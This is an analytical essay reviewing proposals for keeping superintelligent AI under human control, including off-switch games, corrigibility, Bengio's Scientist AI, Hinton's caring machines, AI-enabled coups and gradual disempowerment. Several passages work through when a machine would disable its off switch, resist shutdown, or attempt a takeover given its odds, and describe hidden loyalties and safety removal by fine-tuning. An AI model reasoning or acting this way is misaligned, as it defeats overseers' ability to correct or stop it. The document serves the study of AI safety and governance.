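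One reply is that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models a fallible person in this way, so that they often misjudge trivial actions but rarely allow a disaster. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*.

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² is the variance of its beliefs, which measures how unsure it is. *r* measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value of the action, and *c* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first half of the formula is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge, and the second half is what it would expect to lose if the person overruled it just as often but at random. The robot therefore defers only if it is unsure and the person has reasonably good judgement.

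The reply works well for a passenger who can see that the car is heading for a cliff, but less well for people judging a superintelligence's plans, because high stakes do not help them if they cannot tell what a plan would lead to.

Later work suggests the basic result does not depend on the details of the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot beliefs and any kind of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a robot learned a person's tastes from their choices, such as which of two amounts of butter they preferred in a risotto. The person sometimes chose at random between recipes they liked almost equally. The robot still left its off switch enabled only if it was uncertain what the person wanted.

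### What if the machine has learned all it can?

Russell's machine is supposed to learn about people by observing them, so the uncertainty that makes it defer should shrink. The table uses the example's values of +4 and −5 and varies only the robot's confidence that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|
| 60% | 45% |
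| 80% | 24% |
| 95% | 6% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% |

A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to a person who never errs, since it gets 4 either way. If there is any chance the person will err, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

A robot may also stop deferring while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot in the original example could study the person's past behaviour and judge the action with a 10% error rate. By the formula above, this would be worth 1.96. Deferring to a person with a 20% error rate would be worth 1.52, so the robot would disable the switch and investigate.

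One reply from Russell's side, made in the 2016 paper, is that the off switch would still be useful if a machine knew exactly what people want but lacked some fact about the world that they know. This is plausible for a household robot, but a superintelligence would seldom be less well informed than people. Russell also wants the machine to give some probability, however small, to every logically possible human preference, so that it never becomes completely certain. That rules out the last row of the table but not the row above it, where a robot with a 1% chance of being wrong defers only to people who almost never err.

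Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot less sure than the evidence warrants makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. An overconfident robot, however, is hard to correct, so they recommend that the robot's uncertainty be accurate.

Russell's side could also deny that the loss of deference is a problem, on the grounds that people would give up control only when they no longer needed it. If a machine knows what people want and sees that they are about to make a mistake, they are better off if it ignores them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a robot in this position should take steps to prevent the mistake.

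This reply is sound if the machine's confidence is justified. But a machine that misunderstood how behaviour reveals preferences could become increasingly certain of something false. For example, it might watch people fail to give up smoking and conclude that they do not want to. More such observations would strengthen the error, and people would lose the use of the switch just when they needed it. The 2016 paper leaves the effects of such mistaken models to future work. Russell's approach therefore gives a machine a good reason to accept correction while it is learning, but does not keep people in charge once the machine thinks it has finished learning.

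### Corrigibility as a separate goal

Another approach is to make a machine corrigible, or disposed to accept correction and shutdown, whatever it believes about human preferences. Nate Soares and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky, took this approach in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They wanted to add something to a machine's goals that would make it let people switch it off, without changing how it otherwise behaved.

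One approach is to reward the machine for being shut down. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if people switch it off. It then has a reason to disable the off switch. If its designers add a reward of 10 units for shutdown, it becomes indifferent between running and being shut down. The reward has to be exactly right. With 9 units the machine would still resist, and with 11 it would switch itself off or provoke people into doing so. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, indifference was the best result Soares and his colleagues could achieve.

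An indifferent machine has no reason to resist its overseers, but it also has no reason to keep the off switch working. If an upgrade happened to disconnect the switch and reconnecting it took any effort, the machine would leave it disconnected. Russell's robot would reconnect the switch because it values the information that the person's decision provides. But an indifferent machine avoids the main weakness of Russell's design, which is that the robot becomes less willing to stop as it learns more.

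A machine that learns by trial and error might learn the wrong lessons if people often interrupt it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that, if there are limits on how often people interrupt, some learning methods arrive at the same behaviour as they would without interruptions. This does not show that a machine able to plan ahead would let people interrupt it.

People would remain in charge of a fully corrigible superintelligence, because it would stop when they told it to, even if they were wrong. But they would not necessarily be treated well, because the machine would accept correction from whoever was entitled to give it, including a careless or cruel person, and corrigibility alone would not make its other goals good.

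### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, wants to build a powerful AI that has no goals for people to correct. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but would not act to bring anything about. They want scientists to use it for research, including on how to build a superintelligence safely. They also suggest using it as a guardrail that would check other AI systems' proposed actions and block those too likely to cause harm.

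Bengio thinks today's systems pick up unintended goals in two ways. They learn to imitate people, who want to survive and sometimes deceive, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he explained how his design would avoid the first problem. The training data would label most text as something somebody said, and would use different wording for statements about how the world is. If many people wrote that the Earth is flat, the system would have to explain why they wrote it. It could conclude that the Earth is flat, but a shared false belief would be a better explanation because it fits the rest of the data. Users could then ask what is probably true instead of what a person would say.

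To avoid the second problem, Scientist AI would be trained on a fixed set of data, so it would never be rewarded for the effects of its answers. By contrast, a system rewarded when its election forecasts came true might learn to publish forecasts that sway voters toward the predicted result.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that such a system would be unlikely to turn out dangerous. They consider harms that no single wrong answer could cause. To bring one about, the predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that, under certain conditions,

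probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, they group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

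These numbers are illustrative, because the theorem does not give values for *R* and *C*. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because coordinated deception is a specific pattern, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards that pattern. Both arguments are plausible but need testing on real systems. The paper also concedes that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which would make hidden aims harder to find. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement by the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems that act on the predictor's answers.

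The last of these exclusions matters because companies want AI that acts. Developers can easily turn a predictor into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking that action. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now hopes to do this safely. An agent trained separately from the guardrail might learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He would therefore train a single network to choose actions and predict harm, and stop it from favouring actions for which its harm predictions are unreliable. He believes that similar mathematics can show that this is safe, but the 2026 safety case does not establish it.

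Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics doubt whether the approach would be as sound in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, but a system on the scale of the leading models would cost billions.

As long as Scientist AI only answers questions, people remain in charge, because they decide what to do with the answers. If it is used as a guardrail, it makes some of those decisions itself, because it has to approve or block the actions of other AIs faster than a person could. People would still choose how much risk it should allow. The design does not ensure that people are treated well, because someone could use its honest predictions to plan a war or suppress opponents.

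### Hinton's caring machines

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, doubts that people can stay in charge. He suggested that developers give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would protect people as a mother protects her baby (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying that any smart AI agent would soon want to stay alive and gain more control. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

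Hinton accepts much of Bostrom's account of what a superintelligence would want, but he finds a reason for hope in part of it. If a machine resists changes to its final goal, one that cared about people would resist losing that care. Hinton said that most superintelligent "mothers" would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct because they would not want people to die. Somebody would have to instil that instinct first, however, and Hinton said he did not know how to do that technically, according to Entrepreneur. His claim also covers only "most" of these machines, and a single powerful one that abandoned the instinct could do great harm unless the others restrained it.

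A baby has only weak control over its mother. Its crying affects what she does because she cares about it, but it cannot overrule or replace her. Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as saying that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". He has also warned that a superintelligence could manage people as an adult manages a three-year-old, by offering the equivalent of sweets. The adult holds the power in both comparisons, which differ only in whether the adult cares about the child.

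If Hinton's proposal worked, people would be well treated but would not be in charge. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and friend of Hinton's, objects to this and has called for AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency", TechCentral.ie reports. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own. But TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* lists LeCun's two main safeguards as empathy and submission to humans, and a machine that submits to people is much closer to the assistant Hinton rejects than to a mother. Bengio praised Hinton's idea in a June 2026 interview but said he preferred honest, humble AI that leaves moral choices to people, according to the summary in *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents* (2026).

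### When people and the machine disagree

Suppose people want to stop a project that a superintelligence favours. Either they are wrong and the project would help them, or the superintelligence is wrong and the project would harm them. The table assumes that each design works as its supporters intend.

| Design | If people are mistaken | If the machine is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's uncertain machine | It stops if it is unsure enough; otherwise it continues and people benefit | It stops if it is unsure enough; otherwise it continues and people suffer |
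| A corrigible machine | It stops and people lose the benefit | It stops and people avoid the harm |
| Bengio's predictor | It forecasts the benefit, but people may still cancel the project | It fails to forecast the harm, but people may still cancel the project |
| Hinton's caring machine | It may continue, and people benefit | It may continue, and people suffer |

People could correct a corrigible machine's mistakes, but it would not protect them from their own. A caring machine would protect people from their own mistakes, but, as with a Friendly AI, nobody could correct it afterwards. There is a good case for starting with corrigible machines, because nobody yet knows how to check that a machine cares about people in the right way. If developers built a corrigible machine too cautiously, they could change it later.

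However, a machine that accepts correction can still do harm if the people correcting it use it badly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he sees a way to prevent unintended loss of control, so a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably now the more likely catastrophe. He concluded that "technical safety is not sufficient" and called for international agreements so that no single party could decide how to use the most powerful systems.

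## Would control be enough to prevent catastrophe?

Some people who expect superintelligence think that everything depends on aligning it. On this view, humanity permanently loses power if developers fail, but can ask the aligned machine to solve all its other problems if they succeed. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse reject this "all or nothing" view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). One reason to doubt the view is that, as Bengio fears, a small group could use obedient machines to build a dictatorship. Other writers expect trouble from malicious users, competition that nobody directs, or the very attempt to control a superintelligence.

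### Dangerous knowledge in many hands

The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger is the power a superintelligence confers, whether people or machines use it. A deep understanding of nature serves both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials and much of molecular biology, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would speed up science, so people would reach dangerous discoveries sooner, including some that might otherwise have taken centuries. It would also let people with little money or expertise use these discoveries.

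Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, as they do with today's chatbots. Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable because it works only if every capable system refuses. Armed forces and some open-source groups will want systems without such limits, and they can reuse the methods that made other systems safe. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly released model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a biological weapon. Understanding reality is also a clear training target, whereas people have to keep negotiating what counts as safe.

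Nielsen relies on an idea from Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and a few people would act destructively even at great cost to themselves.

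Nielsen's version is narrower. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He also includes technologies that only states could use. In a case of this kind described by MacAskill and Moorhouse, a nuclear power that built an effective missile defence could attack without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might strike before the defence was finished, even though no one wanted to destroy the world. Bostrom's hypothesis could therefore be true even if no recipe for ruin exists.

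Nobody knows whether either version is true. Nielsen says no recipe for ruin is known yet, and that he and an acquaintance he greatly respects have opposite intuitions that neither can prove. He has better evidence that some people would use such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders went from predicting an apocalypse to trying to cause one. They killed dozens of people but fell far short of their goal. Nielsen thinks most such groups fail because they are incompetent, and a superintelligence could supply the competence they lack.

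A widely available weapon would be dangerous even if almost nobody wanted to use it. Suppose each group that has one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it in any given year, independently of the others. The table shows the chance of at least one successful attack within the year.

| Groups with the weapon | No defence | A defence that stops 99% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
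| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Nielsen thinks a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid nuclear war, but one with thousands of rogue nuclear powers could not.

Supporters of control can point to the right-hand column and reply that aligned superintelligences could help people build the defence. Nielsen accepts that societies have usually coped with new technologies by fixing problems as they appeared, and he expects this to keep working in the short term. He doubts that it will work if dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly. Such capabilities can surprise even well-informed people. Admiral William Leahy, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff and had taught physics, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Defending against a weapon may also be harder than making it.

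MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years, but they see more room for defence. For example, people could guard against engineered diseases by disinfecting indoor air, stockpiling protective equipment and watching for new pathogens. This argument holds if defence is not much harder than attack, and if defenders get the best AI systems first and act on the systems' advice before the weapon spreads. Alignment makes such help possible, but people would still have to pay for the stockpiles. Some defences also carry political risks. Mass surveillance that could catch a terrorist group before it attacked could also help an authoritarian government find its critics.

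A more general reply is that without control nobody can choose an outcome. If a superintelligence ignores its makers, they cannot get it to work on vaccines. This is a good answer to anyone who reads Nielsen as saying that control is unimportant, though he does not deny that a superintelligence could escape control. It shows that people probably need control, unless they are lucky enough to build a benevolent machine that nobody can correct, but it doesn't show that control is enough to prevent catastrophe.

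Whether control would be enough depends on who has it. A cultist can control an unrestricted system that humanity does not control. If people collectively governed every highly capable system, that control would prevent Nielsen's catastrophe, but no method of training a single system could provide it. Governments would also have to decide who may build or own such systems.

Nielsen also claims that alignment work is ultimately counterproductive. Companies struggle to sell erratic systems, so researchers who make AI more reliable also make it more profitable. This attracts money and brings superintelligence closer, while institutions that could limit dangerous technologies develop no faster. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which fits this account because a failure of control slowed the company down.

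Whether alignment work does more harm than good depends on what developers would do without it. If they would wait until they could control their systems, withholding the research would gain time. If they would go ahead anyway for fear of their rivals, withholding it would delay superintelligence a little and make loss of control more likely. It also depends on the kind of research. Teaching a system to follow instructions helps to sell it, but a test that reveals deception may delay its release. Nielsen puts alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, in the same category. He makes a strong case that alignment would leave a serious danger in place, but his case that it makes the danger worse is weaker.

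### Machines that obey a few people

Nielsen worries about too many people having dangerous power, while Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) worry about power becoming too concentrated. In *AI-enabled coups*, they argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy.

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the help of soldiers, police and officials, and any of them might refuse, warn others or change sides. If a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 95% chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them do is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the chance is 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 86%. Real conspirators do not decide independently, since people are more likely to join a coup that they expect to succeed. But the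 calculation shows how much a society is protected by the number of people whose help a tyrant needs.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove that protection. A head of state or a company's leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone at an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into systems that armies and ministries later adopt. The leaders of an AI project could also keep the most capable systems for themselves, gaining an enormous advantage in strategy, hacking and weapons design. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a company at the technological frontier might build an automated army from scratch.

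All of this could happen even if the machines obeyed. Better control could even help people plotting a coup, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd and a perfectly obedient machine would not refuse. A coup would also determine who was entitled to correct a corrigible machine.

A coup in one country is not an existential catastrophe unless the regime lasts and spreads. It might last because a ruler could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing the workforce with fresh copies, whereas human supporters change their minds or die. It might spread because a small economic lead could become overwhelming. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy model in which an economy's growth keeps accelerating, so that its size at time *t* is e<sup>*t*²</sup>. If one country is a single unit of time ahead on the same path, the ratio between the two economies is

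e<sup>(*t*+1)² − *t*²</sup> = e<sup>2*t*+1</sup>.

The leader's economy is about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. If growth accelerated this way for long enough, the leading country could therefore come to dominate the others without a war.

Control-focused writers can reply that an AI willing to carry out a coup is not properly aligned. Developers could train systems to obey the law as well as their owners, so that they would refuse to help with one. This would work if developers chose to do it, if outsiders could check systems for hidden loyalties, and if nobody kept an unrestricted version. Alignment research would help with the checking, because finding a loyalty that a person has hidden in a system is much like finding an aim that the system hides for its own reasons. But the research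 cannot settle which orders a system should refuse. It would have to refuse enough that a dictator could not use it, but not so many that it became hard to correct.

Each danger also makes the other more likely. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust their machines with the weapons and could not easily use people to keep the machines in check. The reader adds that if the machines handed power back to the plotters, this would be some evidence that alignment was working. People who mainly fear loss of control therefore have their own reason to prevent coups, and may have to act early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of a human takeover to arise before the danger of an AI takeover, because an AI would find it easier to help people who already have some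 power than to seize power alone.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose power without any plot to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, even if each system does what its operators ask.

They begin by asking why large institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that institutions need human labour and thought, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A state that depends on its citizens to pay taxes, fight and run its offices has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If taxes on wages fell from 70% of a government's revenue to 5% after automation, a general strike would threaten a twentieth of the budget instead of most of it.

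The process starts with decisions that seem sensible. A company replaces some of its staff because AI does the work better or more cheaply, and competitors that don't follow lose customers. Government offices replace staff too. As people earn less, they have less influence through what they buy, and as the state needs them less, officials have less reason to listen to them. Machines also come to produce much of what people read and watch, so the culture that shapes people's wishes no longer depends on people either.

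These changes reinforce one another. Firms that profit from automation can pay for political influence and win rules that favour more automation. Kulveit and co-authors think people could lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even to secure their basic needs. They regard this as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse include a similar process, called "value erosion", in their list. They point out that competition has historically been a major force for progress but might stop serving people once economies and governments no longer needed them to take part.

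Critics rightly reply that companies and bureaucracies already ignore people's wishes without help from AI. But those organisations still need people to run them, which gives their workers some bargaining power.

Supporters of control also argue that aligned AI could give everyone an honest and capable adviser, which could warn them if they were losing influence and tell them how to stop it. They add that people who own or run organisations would not knowingly give up their power, and that voters could change course if things went badly.

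This reply works if people lose influence because they don't notice it happening, but it works less well if they notice and cannot stop. A manager whose adviser warns against automation still has to compete with firms that automate. The adviser might recommend drastic government reform, but an AI working for that government might decline to help bring it about. Advice is also of little use to people who have already lost their leverage. However, AI could make it easier to act together. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could broker agreements between rivals and that other systems could enforce them. If such agreements came early enough, the warning would have some effect.

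The point about self-interest is stronger, but it doesn't show that most people would keep their power. Shareholders and politicians who want to keep theirs may well succeed, in which case some humans would remain in charge and the claim that all people lose power together would be false. But the richest of them could use the best advisers to gain still more influence at the expense of almost everybody else, which would resemble a slow coup.

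Governments would face a similar problem in deciding whom their AI should obey. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving the AI's decisions instead of making their own. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. Citizens would be more likely to notice and resist a dictatorship than their officials' gradual loss of power.

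*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, offers a guess that such scenarios are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also argues that handing decisions to AI need not be bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might do better. On this view, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

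This objection requires a more demanding kind of alignment than Kulveit and co-authors assume. They assume only that each system does what its operator wants, and a thousand systems serving a thousand competing firms are not equivalent to one that looks after humanity. If developers could build systems that cared about people in general, and people could verify this, a handover might turn out well. The remaining objection would be that people could no longer change their minds, which Li also raises against Hinton's caring machines.

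Another criticism is that AI progress may not continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that Kulveit and co-authors assume it will, as does the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has a related theory of gradual risk. Mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict automation, or leave so few customers that investors withdraw. Such social disruption could be terrible in its own right, but it might prevent the loss of influence from becoming permanent if it came while people still had the means to resist.

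### Can people make peace with a superintelligence?

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig objects to the aim of control itself. In *The problem of superintelligence* (2019), he says that most writers treat superintelligence as the technological problem of controlling what it will do. He argues that this approach rests on questionable assumptions about how intelligent agents behave, and that it might cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. He thinks the problem will probably be the political one of establishing a peaceful relationship between people and the superintelligence.

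Bostrom expects a machine to protect its final goal, but Müller and Cannon think a generally intelligent machine might be able to rethink its goals as it learned about the world. If a superintelligence could do this, its designers could not settle in advance what it would want, and how people treated it might affect what it came to want. If it found that people meant to confine it, or to rewrite it whenever they disliked its conclusions, it might start to regard them as enemies, and people would then have provoked a conflict they could not win.

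MacAskill and Moorhouse offer some support for this. They suggest that AIs with certain freedoms, such as the right to earn wages and own property, might have less reason to deceive people or seize power, because they could pursue their goals openly. They also point out that the same freedoms could make a takeover easier, since the AIs would start with more power.

The earlier example of an AI deciding whether to seize control shows how these two effects compete. The AI got 100 units from cooperating and 1,000 from a successful takeover, so it would attack once its chance of success passed 10%. If better terms raised the value of cooperation to 400, it would hold back until its chance passed 40%. But suppose the property and legal rights it gained also raised its chance of success from 5% to 50%. The AI would then attack, even though it would have cooperated under the old terms. A settlement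 makes people safer only if it raises the value of cooperation enough to offset any increase in the AI's chance of a successful takeover.

The reply that nobody can choose an outcome without control is a stronger objection to Totschnig than to Nielsen. Treaties between countries usually last because each side could hurt the other or gains something from it. People might have nothing to offer a superintelligence and no way to threaten it, in which case they would depend on its goodwill. A machine with a fixed goal such as making paperclips would also have no grievance that an agreement could settle, and it would keep an agreement only as long as doing so produced more paperclips than breaking it.

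Totschnig's proposal is more promising for machines that can change their goals and care how people treat them, or for a period when people and machines have roughly equal power. Even then, people would want to know whether the machines meant to keep their word. Finding out would require some of the same research into hidden aims that control-focused writers want, so treating superintelligence as a political problem would not remove the technological one.

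### What could wait for an aligned superintelligence?

MacAskill and Moorhouse still regard AI takeover as a major and neglected danger. But they object to treating alignment as the only problem to work on in advance, because they expect AI to greatly speed up technological progress. They say that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They think that once AI can substitute for human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will more likely than not happen within a decade, unless countries agree to slow down.

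To show what that would be like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course. Because human thought would not speed up along with technology, it would be as if people had lived through the past century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

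MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important problems of such a period "grand challenges". These include takeover by AI, takeover by people, and new weapons. The table lists some others that could arise even if AI systems followed instructions.

| Challenge | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Fixed values | A regime builds its ideology into AI systems that never waver, or two states bind themselves permanently to a treaty that both come to regret |
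| Digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of AIs that may be conscious, and train them to want servitude or to deny that they have feelings |
| Space | The first country or company to exploit resources beyond Earth grows until it dominates all the others |
| Competition | Countries that cut corners on safety grow faster, and more careful ones lower their standards to keep up |
| Public reasoning | AI persuades people of falsehoods, or people become so wary of persuasion that they ignore important new truths |
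| Abundance | People fail to turn enormous new wealth into better lives |

If some AIs are conscious, controlling them might be part of the harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation these AIs could be in to that of factory-farmed chickens, which have no say in being bred in huge numbers for productivity. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect discoveries that nobody can now foresee, some of which could change how people think about everything else on the list.

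However, not every failure on this list would be an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a development as a grand challenge if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the gap between immediate extinction and an ideal civilisation. Greaves's definition suggests a threshold of 90% of the loss from extinction, though she measures that loss from the future as it now stands and not from an ideal one. A regime that permanently seized 1% of all resources would easily be a grand challenge, but not an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition. The list shows that control would leave many important problems unsolved, but it gives less support to the claim that each of them could ruin humanity's future.

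MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value. Leaving a problem to an aligned superintelligence makes sense when the problem arrives after the superintelligence does, people can still fix it then, and those in charge of the superintelligence want it fixed.

A seizure of power could meet none of the three conditions. It might happen with AI that falls short of superintelligence, and the people who carried it out would then control any superintelligence developed later. They probably wouldn't ask it to restore the old constitution. Other solutions take years to prepare, however good the advice is, because governments have to negotiate treaties and leaders serve fixed terms.

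Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and one thinks it has a 20% chance of coming first. It would probably prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Its rival, despite having better odds, also has something to gain from certainty. Once either country has won, it has everything and no selfish reason to share, so it would have little reason to sign even an excellent agreement drafted by an aligned superintelligence.

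The case for early preparation is weaker if progress is slower. If a century of technological change took fifty years instead of ten, legislatures could correct some of their mistakes along the way and consult better AI systems each time. The danger of a coup depends less on the overall pace, because plotters would need only one period in which loyal machines could replace soldiers and officials and no effective safeguards were in place.

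## What would count as a good outcome, and for whom?

People who kept control of a superintelligence would still have to decide what to use it for, and people disagree about equality, religion, what humans owe animals and much else. An outcome-focused approach therefore needs some way to judge whether one future is better than another, even though nobody is likely to settle these disputes first.

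### A method for people who disagree

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, do not defend any one ethical theory. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the priorities a person already has. Suppose someone thinks governments should now give economic equality a certain weight, X. Superintelligence would bring special circumstances, Y, such as machines that can do almost all human work. The weight this person should give equality in those circumstances is

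f<sub>Y</sub>(X).

In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount. If one voter gives equality a weight of 2 out of 10, another gives it 7, and Y is a reason to add 2, their new weights are 4 and 9. In this invented example, the voters still disagree, but both have reason to push policy in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach, after the kind of map on which an arrow at each point shows a direction of movement. The function can also be more complicated, so that some kinds of inequality might stop mattering while others come to matter more.

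The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. If every ideology called for a different change, f would be just a long list of cases. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude changes that nobody would want everyone to make. If superintelligence gave each of two countries a stronger reason to attack the other, "attack each other more" would be a pattern, but neither country would want it as a general policy.

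They sort their recommendations under four headings.

| Heading | What would be special about superintelligence | What policy should aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | It could create enormous wealth, but also destroy humanity or set off a reckless race | Safe and reasonably fast progress, little chaos, and drastic measures to stabilise the world if catastrophe would otherwise follow |
| Allocation | Everyone would bear the risk, nobody knows who will win, and generosity could become very cheap | A share of the benefits for everyone, and no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
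| Population | Digital minds might suffer, and could multiply very quickly | Protection from mistreatment, and coordinated decisions about creating new minds |
| Process | Events could move fast, and familiar rules could stop working | Wise and technically competent decision-makers who can act quickly and revise old rules |

AI might make some familiar ways of judging outcomes unreliable, including consent. People normally treat a deal as acceptable if both sides agree to it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. A person's agreement would then be very weak evidence that a deal was acceptable, and they suggest that it should perhaps count only if the person had their own AI adviser.

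Bostrom and colleagues give reasons to care more about both preventing catastrophe and keeping power widely spread, but the method does not provide a way to choose between these goals when they conflict. For example, stopping someone from building a cheap doomsday weapon might require worldwide surveillance or a single authority that nobody could challenge, and that authority could seize permanent power for itself.

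### A share for everyone exposed to the risk

In the paper's best-known argument, Bostrom and colleagues consider a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If a company on another continent builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, she will die too. They say fairness therefore requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefits if superintelligence goes well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them. The principle is most useful when people could not be compensated after the harm, for example because they would be dead.

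This argument will not persuade someone who doesn't care about fairness, but a second one appeals to self-interest. Most people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer, so they have reason to agree to share the winnings while nobody knows who will win, just as the two racing countries described earlier do. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power. Most people would rather be certain of running their own life than have a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none, even though the expected number of lives is one in both cases.

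Sharing could also become cheap. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of GDP would give every person $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and other goods. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the income alone would cost

7.6 billion × $40,000 = $304 trillion a year.

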